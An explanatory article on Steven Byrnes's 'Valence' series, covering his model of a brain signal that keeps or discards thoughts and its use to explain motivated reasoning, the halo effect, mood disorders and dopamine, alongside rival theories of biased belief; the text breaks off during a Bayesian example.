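# Steven Byrnes's Valence series: a brain signal behind motivated reasoning

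## What Byrnes means by valence and how the signal works

In psychology, "valence" usually refers to the positive or negative character of an emotion, though Colombetti's *Appraising Valence* describes many different meanings of the word in emotion theory alone. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the learning algorithms of the human brain, uses the word in a narrow sense of his own, for a single brain signal that marks whatever a person is thinking at the moment as worth keeping or dropping. He set out the idea in December 2023 in *Valence*, a series of five posts and an appendix on LessWrong, an internet forum with many readers in AI safety.

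- *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* defines the signal and places it in a general account of how the brain learns and decides.
- *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* covers desires, values and moral reasoning, all of which Byrnes takes to rest on valence.
- The third post turns to beliefs, including motivated reasoning (reasoning that a person's wishes steer) and the halo effect (a general impression that colours judgements about particulars).
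- The fourth is about liking and admiring other people, and about social status.
- *[Valence series] 5. "Valence Disorders" in Mental Health & Personality* offers three hypotheses: depression results when the valence of every thought shifts downwards, mania when it shifts upwards, and narcissistic personality disorder when it swings to extremes.
- The appendix deals with pleasure and displeasure.

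Byrnes argues mostly from everyday examples, such as opening a window or fetching a sweater, which illustrate the model but do not test it.

### Two kinds of learning and one control signal

Byrnes starts from the claim that the brain learns in two ways at once. Self-supervised learning builds a world-model, the part of the brain that predicts and imagines, which he also calls the Thought Generator. It does this by predicting the next sensory input and correcting the error. Someone who expects a ball to bounce, and sees it land with a thud, will expect something different from that ball next time. The second way is reinforcement learning, in which signals of reward and punishment teach the brain which actions and thoughts to repeat. Someone who drops the ball on their own foot to see what happens, and finds that it hurts, will probably not try it again.

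Byrnes uses the word "thought" broadly, for everything a person has in mind at one moment: plans, perceptions, memories, and whatever the person is attending to. The world-model produces the thought, and the reinforcement-learning system assigns it a valence.

Suppose the thought "I could open the window right now" comes to mind. If its valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and because it includes a plan for immediate movement, the person gets up and opens the window. If its valence is negative, the brain discards the thought and the world-model supplies another, partly at random. The same rule carries sequences forward, so a person halfway through a song keeps singing while valence stays positive. In the longer run the brain learns to stop producing thoughts that it keeps discarding. (Anxious thoughts seem to break this rule, since they are unwelcome and yet persist.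 Byrnes attributes them to a separate mechanism, involuntary attention.)

Byrnes compares valence to the way some bacteria move. A bacterium swims straight ahead for a while (a "run"), then turns in a random new direction (a "tumble"). Positive valence corresponds to the run, which means continuing with the current activity and plans. Negative valence corresponds to the tumble. Byrnes guesses that human valence descends in an unbroken line from a similar control signal in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago.

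Byrnes argues that valence is a single signal that many brain systems contribute to. He compares it to a motor neuron in the spinal cord, which alone controls a muscle although many brain systems influence the neuron. Similarly, in his account, only the final valence signal determines what happens to a thought.

Byrnes treats valence as a property of thoughts rather than actions. A person with mixed feelings about the gym may find "I will keep my New Year's resolution" appealing and "I will go to that loud, cold, smelly place" unappealing, even though both thoughts are about the same trip.

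Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone cites a dreaded task that they did anyway, he replies that something in the thought must have motivated them, perhaps the prospect of getting it over with. No example of behaviour can therefore count against this claim. The underlying claim, that the brain contains one signal with these effects, could be false, and Byrnes accepts that it is open to dispute. To settle it, researchers would need a way to identify the signal other than by watching what people do.

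### Pleasure and imagined feelings

Byrnes distinguishes valence, which tracks motivation, from hedonic tone, his term for pleasure or displeasure. A person who feels cold downstairs may go up to fetch a sweater. Climbing the stairs is no fun, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence because it includes the expected warmth, so the person keeps going. People would speak of pleasure only when the good thing is happening now, as during a back massage. A thought can also have negative valence without being unpleasant. For example, a student may think "subtract 3 from both sides", see that it will not help and move on.

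Carruthers, in *On Valence*, also treats valence as a common currency for decisions, at least intuitive ones, but he describes it as the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of desires, emotions and moods. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism, rather than being a kind of command ("more of this!"). Byrnes's signal has features of both, since it affects a thought much as a command would and is based partly on a learned estimate of how good the thought is.

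Byrnes also distinguishes real valence from imagined valence. Someone who pictures a purple tree outside the window can also picture how they would feel on seeing it. That imagined feeling is part of the thought, and it can differ from what the person feels at that moment. In Byrnes's clearest example, a person who says "in that situation I would be so incredibly angry" may show only signs of mild anger, such as a slightly raised heart rate and slightly clenched hands.

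Byrnes proposes that the valence signal goes to two places, which would explain how people can imagine a valence. In one, it acts as the control signal that keeps or discards thoughts. A copy also reaches the world-model as sense data, alongside sights and sounds, and the world-model learns to predict it just as it learns to predict how a ball will move. A person who imagines a plan as having negative valence may picture themselves lacking the motivation to pursue it, but if the plan's real valence is negative, they stop picturing it at all. Imagined valence can influence real valence, which is one reason people confuse them. Later in the series, Byrnes uses the copied signal to explain the halo effect. He gives no anatomical evidence for the copy in the introduction, and one reader asked him in the comments whether any existed.

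### How a thought gets its valence

Byrnes traces all valence back to innate drives, which are circuits that the genome builds and that mark some situations as good, such as eating when hungry, and others as bad, such as pain. He places them mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the brain instead learns from scratch in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of an earlier series on AI that would learn and decide much as the brain does. A goal such as "get out of debt" is not an innate drive, because it consists of learned concepts that no gene specifies.

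Most thoughts do not trigger an innate drive directly. For these the brain relies on a valence guess, an estimate that it learns from the valences of earlier thoughts. In the appendix Byrnes describes the actual valence as a weighted average of this guess and a signal from the innate circuitry, which he identifies with hedonic tone. If X is the current thought, V(X) the guess, h the hedonic tone and w a weight between 0 and 1, then:

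actual valence = w × h + (1 − w) × V(X)

The innate circuitry sets w from moment to moment. The sweater example shows how wanting and liking can differ. If the climb has a hedonic tone of −1, the guess is +3 and w is 0.25 (all invented numbers), the actual valence is +2, and the person keeps climbing while mildly disliking it.

Byrnes explains the circuit through its two extremes. At w = 1, which he calls override, the innate signal alone determines valence. A thirsty person feels water on the tongue, and the brainstem has direct evidence that something good is happening, whatever the guess was. The brain then corrects the guess towards the innate signal. In the usual notation, with α for a small learning rate:

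V(X) ← V(X) + α × (h − V(X))

Ten seconds of enjoying a massage will therefore raise the valence guess for thoughts about massages, so the idea of booking one will be appealing next week.

At w = 0 the circuit defers to the guess. A person working on a mathematics problem gives the brainstem almost nothing to go on, so the guess simply becomes the valence. While the thought stays the same, the guess confirms itself and nothing changes. When thought X gives way to thought Y, the brain moves the earlier guess towards the later one:

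V(X) ← V(X) + α × (V(Y) − V(X))

This is a form of temporal-difference learning, a standard method in AI, but with no reward and no discounting of the future. For example, opening Twitter can become appealing because a "like" often follows. The sequence can also happen entirely within a train of thought.

Textbook temporal-difference learning poses an obvious difficulty because it passes value back only one time step per attempt. At about a third of a second per step, a person would have to take some ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. Byrnes answers that human concepts extend over time. The concept "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite, so whatever the brain learns at the bite immediately applies on the bus too.

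Byrnes's circuit also differs from the textbook one, whose value estimate adds up all expected future rewards. His valence guess predicts roughly what the next override will be. In support, he observes that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He adds that a summing circuit could produce the same result with a more complicated reward signal, so the example supports his version only mildly.

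Byrnes is least confident in his account of hedonic tone. He put the chance that he would find the appendix importantly wrong within a year or two at perhaps 30 percent. One reader asked how an innate circuit could respond to an email from a close friend or the successful end of a research project, since no genome can specify such things. Byrnes replied that the circuit is innate but many of its inputs come from learned predictors, dozens to hundreds of them, for disgust, arousal and so on. He added a note saying this in April 2026. The reply resolves the contradiction, but it leaves much of the explanation to predictors that the appendix omits from its diagrams.

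### Whether valence adds up over the parts of a thought

Byrnes proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted sum of the valences of its parts. For example, the valence of the thought of a teddy bear on a bed would draw on the person's valence for this bear, for teddy bears in general, for fuzzy things and for things on the bed, with weights that depend on what the person is attending to. This lets him speak of the valence of a concept. If "the moon" has positive valence for someone, then the thought "someday I'll visit the moon" probably will too.

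Byrnes raised the main counterexample himself. The less a person likes an enemy, the more they enjoy the thought of fighting or defeating that enemy, so the disliked concept raises the thought's valence instead of lowering it. In the 2023 version of the second post, Byrnes answered that "the enemy as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with positive valence, even though the plain concept of the enemy has negative valence. He wrote that concepts can be subtler than his examples suggest. He declined to go further, partly because he did not know the details and partly because he thought publishing them would help people build human-level AI more than it would help make such AI safe.

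A reader called this post hoc and potentially ad hoc. The reader wrote that Byrnes had put together a second family of concepts to fit the linear model, without giving any reason to expect that such a family would always exist. The reader also asked how a person comes to have the privileged set of concepts that explains their valences. Byrnes conceded that the reader had every right to be sceptical, but said that little else in the series depends on the claim apart from a passage on brainstorming, which needs only a weaker version.

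In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage to apply the weighted sum only to the valence guess. Actual valence follows the same sum only when the circuit defers to the guess, and an innate drive can push it to any value. He now argues that pleasure at an enemy's defeat comes from innate social drives that override the guess. He suggests that when people think about the absence of something bad, such as avoiding a traffic jam, they mostly imagine the clear road, which is good in itself. Or they may alternate between picturing the jam and feeling relief that it is not there. He says he is not sure of the details.

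This is a better answer than the first, because the override was already in the model for other reasons and Byrnes did not invent it to save the sum. But it doesn't answer all of the reader's objection. Suppose a person welcomes an enemy's defeat and dreads a friend's. If the guess adds up the parts with equal weights, "enemy" plus "defeat" must be above zero and "friend" plus "defeat" below it, so "enemy" must have a higher valence than "friend", which is absurd. No amount of learning can make such a guess right about both defeats. Either the innate drive has to override it every time, or the guess needs an extra part such as "defeat of an enemy", which is very close to the special concept of 2023. Byrnes still gives no rule for what counts as a part. Until he does, and can also say in advance when a drive will override the guess, any failure of the sum can be explained by a missing part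 or an override.

### Depression, mania and narcissism

If valence controls which thoughts the brain keeps, a general distortion of the signal should have wide effects. Byrnes suggests that in depression, almost every thought gets a negative valence. The brain immediately drops the thought "I'm going to get out of bed," for example, though it may still keep an unusually attractive plan, such as scratching a very itchy bite. Getting up then takes what people call willpower, which Byrnes describes as forming a version of the thought that focuses on the benefits and ignores the drawbacks, so that its valence is barely positive. He does not know whether the loss of pleasure in depression causes the negative shift, results from it, or is a separate effect of the same cause.

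Mania would be the reverse, with every plan that comes to mind seeming excellent, so the person acts on it with the impulsiveness, poor judgement and high energy typical of the condition. Byrnes does not explain manic psychosis this way, because psychosis also occurs in schizophrenia without unusually positive valence, and sometimes in depression. He suspects a chemical link instead, since both valence and psychosis involve dopamine, which certain neurons use for signalling.

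Byrnes had proposed that in narcissism almost every thought is either very positive or very negative, so a patient sees the same acquaintance as a saint at one time and as irredeemable at another. He withdrew this hypothesis in May 2026 and now suspects that the disorder begins with unusually strong bodily arousal when another person pays attention to the patient.

The two remaining hypotheses concern the immediate mechanism and leave root causes open. When a reader argued that disrupted sleep is the main cause of mood disorders, Byrnes agreed that sleep might be a useful point for treatment, but saw little evidence that it usually starts the illness. The valence account could be true whether or not it does. The account is also hard to refute from symptoms alone, because Byrnes expects real patients to have additional symptoms that are unrelated to valence except through a shared cause. The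 match between the model and the symptoms is suggestive at most, and Byrnes calls himself very far from an expert on mental health and says he worked from reading, without experience of these conditions.

### Dopamine

Byrnes holds that valence corresponds to something specific in the brain. In much simpler animals, he says, it is literally the combined firing of a population of dopamine neurons. He considers that close to true in mammals, with caveats he did not spell out. He was replying to a reader of the first post, who had asked whether valence might instead be spread over many brain systems, or be only a summary of how thoughts compete, much as "fitness" summarises how organisms compete.

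In his more detailed account of the circuit, dopamine has a somewhat different role. The striatum, a large structure deep in the brain, produces the valence guess, and dopamine neurons carry the signal that trains it. Byrnes leaves open whether that training signal is the actual valence or the error in the guess. An experimenter would need to know which, because a neuron carrying valence would keep firing throughout a pleasant and fully expected massage, while a neuron carrying the error would return to baseline once the guess was right.

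Byrnes describes dozens of dopamine neuron signals that correlate with all kinds of things, and some of these neurons fire in bursts when something unpleasant happens. He explains most of the unpleasant cases by assigning the neurons to other learned predictors, such as those for freezing in fear or releasing stress hormones. In an earlier post on dopamine, he wrote that almost any correlation an experimenter might find was probably consistent with his picture. A reader objected that this didn't count as support, since a good model should rule some findings out, and Byrnes granted that the discussion had problems. He has since kept many of his views on dopamine private because he thinks they might do more to advance AI than to make it safe, and this limits what anyone else can test.

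Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and higher cognition during his research career and commented on drafts of the series, thinks the theory is true, important, and consistent with a vast range of dopamine experiments. But he wrote under the first post that "the evidence isn't adequate to firmly establish that dopamine signals valence", and gave this as part of the reason he had never properly written up the same idea himself.

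## Two ways valence can change what a person believes

A person's wishes can affect their beliefs through both roles that Byrnes gives valence. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, attributes motivated reasoning to valence's role as a control signal, where it affects which evidence and arguments the person considers. He attributes the halo effect to its role as sense data, where it influences how the world-model sorts things into categories.

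### Why wishing does not fill a wallet

People don't keep opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding cash. Byrnes's explanation is that self-supervised learning, rather than reward and punishment, directly trains the world-model's predictions. When a person expects cash and sees none, the prediction error corrects the world-model towards what they saw, whether or not they like it.

People can get around this protection because they choose much of what their world-model learns from. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. They can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the first fifty, and avoid thinking about how they found them. The world-model learns from these stories as it would from any others, and the person ends up with a strong and sincere belief. All fifty stories may be true, but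 they were selected in a biased way, which the person couldn't detect from the stories alone.

The loophole also affects what people are willing to think through. Suppose someone believes X and finds the idea of doubting it unappealing. Perhaps their friends would respect them less, or they would have to rethink everything connected with X, or they like to think of themselves as knowledgeable. They have learned that taking a good argument against X seriously sometimes leads to doubting X. Because people plan ahead, the unappealing outcome makes even the first step unappealing, so this person never properly reads the argument. This can happen even if they sincerely wish they wanted to read it.

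Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, describes the same process as a miniature "ugh field", LessWrong slang for a topic that a person's mind flinches away from. In his account, a brief thought or an old association is enough to predict the discomfort of being wrong and the work of revising related beliefs, and the person turns away before consciously facing the conclusion. Herd worked on a US intelligence research programme on cognitive bias from 2011 to 2014, and he recommends Byrnes's series as a perfect description of the psychology. His agreement is informed but not independent, because he already held much the same view.

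### The coconut and the widget

Byrnes models one way this can happen in more detail. Someone wants to open a coconut but does not know how. They hold the end of the plan in mind ("and then the coconut is open") and search for a beginning that would plausibly lead there. The search may take a while, and most ideas will fail. But every thought in the search includes the desired end, which adds positive valence, so the person keeps searching.

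Suppose someone has designed a widget and now looks for reasons it might fail. The search has the same form, but this time the end is "and then the widget fails", which would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work. This adds negative valence to every thought in the search, so the person is likely to avoid starting, or to stop at the slightest excuse. Byrnes suggests that this is why organisations often give the job of attacking a plan to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail.

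In a reply to the reader Charlie Steiner, Byrnes traced the problem to a conflict between two tasks. The thought "the widget will fail" should count against a plan when a person is choosing one, but when they are looking for flaws, they should pursue that thought. Byrnes thinks the brain evaluates the thought the same way in both cases.

The model also explains why people sometimes spend more time on unwelcome arguments, which seems to conflict with its claim that people avoid them. In an experiment that Herd cites, people with strong political views spent longer on arguments against their own side than on arguments for it. They used most of the extra time to attack the opposing arguments, and finding an argument wrong was an outcome they wanted, like the open coconut.

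Byrnes warns that people do not always want to succeed. When an adult tells a small child to do something alone, the child may pretend to be unable to do it, to prove that the request was unreasonable. Byrnes says that adults sometimes want to fail too, but hide it better, even from themselves. This is plausible, but it makes the model harder to test, because someone who eagerly looks for flaws in their own plan might secretly want it to fail.

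Byrnes still gives the basic account in *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, a post from a later series that he last revised in July 2026.

### How people manage to look for their own mistakes

People do sometimes look for flaws in their plans, and Byrnes proposes two ways to make this easier. The first is to make being wrong less painful, for instance by not building an identity around a belief, or by planning how to cope if it is false. The second is to take pride in checking, so that thoughts such as "I'm the kind of person who always looks for flaws" have positive valence. He suggests spending time with people who admire the habit.

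The weighted-sum model shows how the remedies could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thought of looking for flaws has two equally weighted parts, "the widget fails" at −6 and "an interesting puzzle" at +2. The average is −2, so the brain drops the thought. Now suppose the first remedy halves the pain of failure, and the second adds a third part, pride in checking, at +4.

| | The widget fails | An interesting puzzle | Pride in checking | Average |
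|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −6 | +2 | none | −2 |
| Error less painful | −3 | +2 | none | −0.5 |
| Pride in checking | −6 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| Both | −3 | +2 | +4 | +1 |

In this example, the average is positive only with both remedies together, so the search continues only then. If the possible flaw were twice as painful, at −12, both remedies together would only bring the average to zero. So if the model is right, people will find it hardest to look for the mistakes that would be most painful to find.

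In many areas people learn to check their beliefs without special effort. Hardly anyone reasons wishfully about whether they packed an umbrella, because if they are wrong they get wet, and the brain soon learns from that. A mistaken political opinion rarely does direct and immediate harm to the person who holds it. Byrnes therefore expects motivated reasoning to be much more common in politics, and thinks wider use of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could help a little.

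### Worry as a counterexample

Byrnes accepts that worry is a counterexample to his account of brainstorming, because people often dwell on things they dread. His example is a parent whose child has missed curfew, and who stares out of the window imagining an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. If people kept brainstorming only toward ends they wanted, this parent would have to secretly want the child to be in danger. Byrnes thinks that may be true in rare cases, such as when the parent had argued against letting the child go out and wants to be proved right, but false in most.

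Byrnes explains this by involuntary attention, which the valence system does not control. A very itchy arm makes it almost impossible to think about anything else. The brain may discard an unpleasant thought about the itch, but attention stays on the itch, so the next thought will be about it too, and may even be the same thought. Byrnes argues that the feeling of anxiety captures attention in the same way. An anxious person can still connect the feeling with different things, such as their health or what other people think of them, and can zip up a coat at the same time.

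In April 2026 he added that anxiety may work like the reflex that makes people turn towards a sudden loud noise. Each reflex would direct attention to the anxious feeling and bring a burst of negative valence, displeasure and bodily arousal. In intense anxiety this might happen several times a second.

A review by Mattioni (2025) suggests that the line between voluntary and involuntary is less clear for this kind of thinking. It compares repetitive thoughts to walking, which people can do without thinking but can also direct, rather than to the heartbeat, which they cannot directly control. This partly fits Byrnes's account, in which anxiety limits the subject of a person's thoughts without fixing their content. But if rumination is largely a habit, learning from reward probably helps maintain it, and involuntary attention is only part of the explanation.

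In a comment on Byrnes's post, a reader called StartAtTheEnd agreed with most of the series but thought it treated worry as a small exception when it should be a core part of the model. StartAtTheEnd argued that the brain is built mainly for survival, and so for preventing bad things, and suggested that the strength of this tendency depends on how neurotic a person is. The evidence was mostly personal, but if ordinary people spend much of their time imagining what could go wrong, involuntary attention has to explain a large share of human thought. Frequent worry and motivated reasoning could both be common, since a person can worry constantly about their health and never look for the flaw in a widget.

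Byrnes had already suggested in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* that one way people can think about a threat without involuntary attention is to turn the thought of avoiding a bad outcome into the thought of achieving its opposite. For example, someone who hates the idea of losing a war can plan for victory instead.

Another reader proposed that the brain instead estimates how much further thought could improve each situation, and directs attention to whichever offers the largest gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a looming disaster has a value of −10 and that further thought could improve it to −4. The expected gain is 6. A pleasant prospect at +5 that needs no more planning offers a gain of 0, so the person thinks about the disaster. This explains useful worry simply. It less easily explains the parent at the window, who can do almost nothing and worries anyway. It also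 implies that people should be keen to look for flaws in a widget before they build it, when finding one would save the most. The reader granted that Byrnes's account might fit motivated reasoning better.

The exception narrows the theory without refuting it, because it means valence cannot be the only thing that determines which thoughts keep coming back. Anyone with an itch has experienced involuntary attention, so it is not an invention to save the theory. But Byrnes can explain dwelling on something wanted by valence and dwelling on something dreaded by involuntary attention, so neither pattern counts against him. His 2026 addition links involuntary attention to bodily arousal, which offers a possible test. If calm people who took no pride in checking, and had nothing to gain from failure, kept listing ways their plans could fail, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

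Byrnes also thinks worry can help people find their mistakes, although he does not recommend it. He believes his own writing benefits from a slight, occasional fear of publishing something foolish. A reader, Lorxus, replied that mild anxiety does not work very well, and that a person must first have been desperate not to deceive themselves. Both were drawing largely on their own experience.

### Valence as a feature of things

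Valence can also change beliefs through the copy of the signal that reaches the world-model. Byrnes counts this copy as a sense, like balance, hunger and the position of the limbs. The brain forms categories by grouping similar things, and he argues that it compares their valence as well as features like appearance and smell.

Valence hardly matters for some categories. A person can love sparrows and dislike hummingbirds and still classify both as birds. Valence is essential to other categories, such as "pest" and "roadblock", which nobody applies to something they are glad to have. Many words fall somewhere between. Byrnes imagines a person who likes religion, dislikes Scientology, and says that "Scientology isn't really a religion". In his view, this person is doing the same thing as someone who refuses to describe a miserable life as "flourishing", because in both cases the disliked thing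 does not seem to belong in the category.

*[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* does not treat this as a mistake in itself. Someone may use "cult" to mean a close-knit ideological group they dislike, just as everyone uses "contamination" for mixtures they do not want. Confusion begins when the same person insists that "cult" is a neutral description. Byrnes notes that checklists for identifying cults never include an entry saying the group is bad overall. Two people can also argue about "religion" without noticing that the word means something good to one of them and something bad to the other.

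Byrnes guesses that this arrangement evolved for a good reason. Brains build world-models to make decisions and use valence to judge whether a decision is good, so categories that ignored valence would be less useful. The downside is that people find it unnatural to describe the world separately from how they feel about it.

Gunnar_Zarncke, another reader, doubted that the brain needs valence as an input for this. People can observe their own thoughts after having them, and he argued that feeding the world-model's output back into it would be enough for the grouping. He also warned that using a control signal as an input could have unexpected effects, as feedback does in electronic amplifiers. Byrnes did not reply. The objection is serious because a world-model that could observe which thoughts last might learn what the person likes without receiving a copy of the valence signal. Either mechanism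 would produce the Scientology example, so the example supports the claim that liking affects categories but not Byrnes's explanation of how.

### Being for or against something

A concept as broad as "capitalism" can have a valence too, which Byrnes treats as a learned rule of thumb. If the concept has positive valence for someone, then the more a plan or possible future seems to involve capitalism, the more they will tend to want it. The brain needs such rules to judge new proposals.

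Byrnes uses this to explain arguments that the blogger Scott Alexander described as meaningless, such as whether a person is pro-Israel or pro-Palestine. That is not a question of fact, morality or policy, and someone can favour two states with a particular border without having answered it. Byrnes's explanation is that one side links the concept to good things and the other links it to bad things. He adds that the argument can still have consequences, because it changes a rule of thumb that people later apply to specific decisions.

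The rule works badly when a concept covers very different things. "Religion" includes both ancient Shinto rituals and a Pope-themed souvenir from the Vatican. Someone with strong feelings about the whole category will either misjudge some of its members or redefine it to preserve the feeling. Byrnes likes "capitalism" and a friend of his dislikes it, but they tend to agree on specific economic policies because they also disagree about what counts as capitalism. He advises asking about particulars, such as whether "communism" means Stalin's, Deng's or that of a small band of hunter-gatherers.

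### The halo effect, and when it is reasonable

Byrnes defines the halo effect broadly, to cover companies and ideas as well as people, and bad impressions as well as good ones. For example, people who like Amazon will probably rate the chance that it is breaking antitrust law lower than people who dislike it will. He thinks such effects have some combination of three causes.

People may hear a factual question as a question about whether they approve, in which case their answer reflects a misunderstanding and is weak evidence of how they reason. Or they may understand the question, but its words still have a valence for them. For example, someone who dislikes Ahmed and has to judge whether he is a talented ballet dancer must decide whether a disliked person fits a category of mostly liked things. People can learn to correct for the influence of valence, and Byrnes thinks they may even overcorrect,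 which is one reason he finds experiments on the halo effect hard to interpret.

The third cause is that valence can be real evidence. A company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes good tyres as well. Byrnes imagines a world in which murderers tend to wear purple shirts. People there would come to dislike purple shirts, and would later notice that wearing purple, which they now see as a bad trait, tends to go with another bad trait, being a murderer. They would be right, because they learned the dislike from that correlation.

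Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 are murderers, and that 6 of those 10 wear purple, as do 99 of the other 990. Then 6 of the 105 people in purple are murderers, or about 6 percent, compared with 1 percent overall. A dislike of people in purple would carry real information, but 99 of the 105 people disliked would be innocent. People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a driver likes a company for its mufflers and guesses that its tyres are good too. If the driver then likes the company more for its tyres, and thinks even better of the mufflers as a result, the driver has learned nothing new. A person who likes Amazon only because a parcel came early also has almost no evidence about antitrust law.

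### Liking and admiring people

Byrnes extended the idea to other people in *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*. If Beth is a devoted fan of the singer Alice, the concept of Alice has, in his terms, positive valence in Beth's brain. Beth wants to know what Alice thinks, and if Alice likes a certain bar, Beth assumes it must be great. This kind of liking does not require approval. Byrnes says a person can feel it for Genghis Khan while knowing he was responsible for tens of millions of deaths.

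In June 2026 he wrote that very little of the post was still worth reading. He now thinks that when one person thinks about another, innate social drives almost always override the learned valence guess, which leaves little room for the weighted sum the post relied on. He expects valence to have something to do with how the brain classes people as friends or enemies, but says the details are still a mystery to him.

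Byrnes had already withdrawn a related claim in May 2025. He had proposed that if Beth admires Alice and Alice skateboards, Beth's good feeling about Alice will spread to skateboarding, so Beth will want to skateboard too. He now thinks this happens only in the short term. When Beth imagines herself on a skateboard, Alice is not there and no innate drive responds, so Beth's brain gradually learns to distinguish "me skateboarding" from "Alice skateboarding". By the same reasoning, people who dislike purple shirts should slowly lose that dislike if they meet harmless people wearing purple every day, but keep it if they avoid them.

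## Rival explanations and what the experiments show

Valence is one of several explanations for why people believe what suits them. In some rival accounts, wishes also influence beliefs, but through a different mechanism. Other accounts explain these beliefs without referring to wishes.

### The lion and the Bitcoin arrow

The blogger Scott Alexander had already suggested that motivated reasoning is misapplied reinforcement learning. On this view, the brain learns to avoid unwelcome thoughts for the same reason it learns to avoid painful actions. But seeing a lion is also very unpleasant, and people don't learn to stop seeing lions.

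In Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, several readers answered that being eaten is worse than being frightened, so seeing the lion is better in the long run. Alexander replied with a case in which a misreading is never punished. An investor who will never sell checks the price of Bitcoin every day, and feels clever when the arrow is green and stupid when it is red. The investor still doesn't start to see red arrows as green. Alexander thought that perception might be protected from reward learning, or that the brain might be unable to change how the arrow looks without damaging the rest of its vision.

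Byrnes's series takes the first option, as in the example of the empty wallet. He also described a second safeguard in a comment to Alexander. He believes that a visual area that helps decide what to attend to in a scene has its own reward signal, which rewards noticing something scary. The decision to open an email depends on the main signal instead. This would explain why people leave letters from the tax office unopened but rarely misread the ones they open. Alexander recalled doing something similar while on a diet. He walked through a friend's kitchen and glanced at the edge of the counter, avoiding the part where the brownies were most likely to be.

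### Beliefs that pay

An evolutionary theory associated with the biologist Robert Trivers holds that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. Someone who believes his own claim shows no signs of lying, so he is less likely to be caught and punished. Byrnes thinks this is probably true "on the margin", but he thinks motivated reasoning would arise without it. Alexander points out that the theory explains why self-deception is useful but not how the brain does it. The genome has only about 20,000 genes and cannot easily specify a rule such as "believe whatever helps you persuade". Reward learning could produce much the same result with machinery the brain already has, so both accounts could be true.

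Unlike Byrnes's account, the persuasion theory predicts that people will be most biased about things they need to convince others of. Experiments in which people have to argue for a side, described below, give this some support. But *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) cites a study in which people came to favour one side of a dispute after only imagining that they had a role in it. If the persuasion theory is right, the habit of biased reasoning must continue even when there is no one to convince.

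Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, treats belief as an unconscious bet. The brain first estimates how likely each hypothesis is from the evidence. It then works out the expected value of accepting each one, and the person consciously believes whichever has the higher value. In one of Rigoli's examples, the evidence gives climate change a probability of 0.2. Accepting it is worth 10 to the person if it is true and 2 if it is false:

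value of accepting = 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6

If accepting the opposite view is worth only 2, the person believes in climate change, although their own brain considers it unlikely.

This model does not predict wishful thinking in general. If climate change turned out to be a hoax, the relief would be the same whether or not the person had believed in it, so the relief does not favor either belief. The prediction depends instead on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rigoli cites an experiment by Harris and colleagues (2009) about a child who picks apples in an orchard where some are deadly. Participants thought a poisoned apple more likely when the child's father could still put up a fence than when he could do nothing. Missing a danger is worse if someone could have prevented it.

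Rigoli and Byrnes disagree about whether the brain keeps an unbiased estimate alongside a biased one. In Rigoli's model it does, and a strong enough reason to be accurate should lead people to use it. In Byrnes's account, someone who has read fifty selected news stories about violent socialists has no better estimate to use. Simon and Read report that people assigned to one side of a case remained biased even when offered up to €100 for an unbiased judgement. That is easier to explain if they had no accurate estimate, though €100 may have been too little to make them use one.

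### Beliefs that fit together

Simon and Read argue that the mind looks for the set of beliefs that fit together best. They model beliefs as a network. Each belief has a strength x, which is positive if the person accepts it and negative if they reject it. Each pair has a link w, which is positive if the two beliefs support each other and negative if they conflict. The network adjusts the strengths to make this sum as large as it can:

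coherence = ½ Σ Σ w<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

For example, Bob thinks Jim is stupid, then learns that Jim wrote some poems Bob loves. If both beliefs have strength 1 and the link between them is −1, coherence is −1. Bob can raise coherence to 1 by rejecting either belief. When a researcher asked people what Bob would do, 46 percent expected him to think better of Jim and 29 percent expected him to think worse of the poems.

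In an experiment by Holyoak and Simon (1999), participants rated six largely unrelated points and later decided a libel case that depended on all six. At first, only 3 of the 21 correlations among the points and the verdict were statistically significant, but 20 were significant after participants had decided the case. In another version, the researchers told some participants that the defendant had a history of ruining companies. These participants judged his motives more harshly, but they also changed their views on how important free speech on the internet is.

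Coherence theory therefore predicts that beliefs will shift to fit each other even when nobody cares about the outcome. Byrnes's account of motivated reasoning does not predict this, although his account of the halo effect comes close, since a participant who dislikes the defendant may come to dislike everything on his side of the case. Simon and Read also include wishes and feelings in the network. In one of their studies, participants were more likely to think a student innocent of cheating if they knew that a drunk driver had killed her brother.

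The theory explains a great deal, partly because it is compatible with many outcomes. Bob's beliefs become coherent whether he changes his mind about Jim or about the poems, and the theory can't be used to predict which he will do unless we know how strongly he holds each belief.

### Different starting beliefs

The most serious challenge to any theory of motivated reasoning is that people with different beliefs should respond differently to the same evidence, even if they want only the truth.

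Suppose two people read a study finding that a policy does not work. One was 90 percent sure beforehand that it works, and the other was 90 percent sure that it doesn't. Both think there is an even chance that the study is sound, in which case its finding is correct. If it is flawed, its finding is no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the first person should now think there is a 17 percent chance that the study is sound, and the second a 64 percent chance. They now disagree sharply about the study's quality, though neither has made a mistake.

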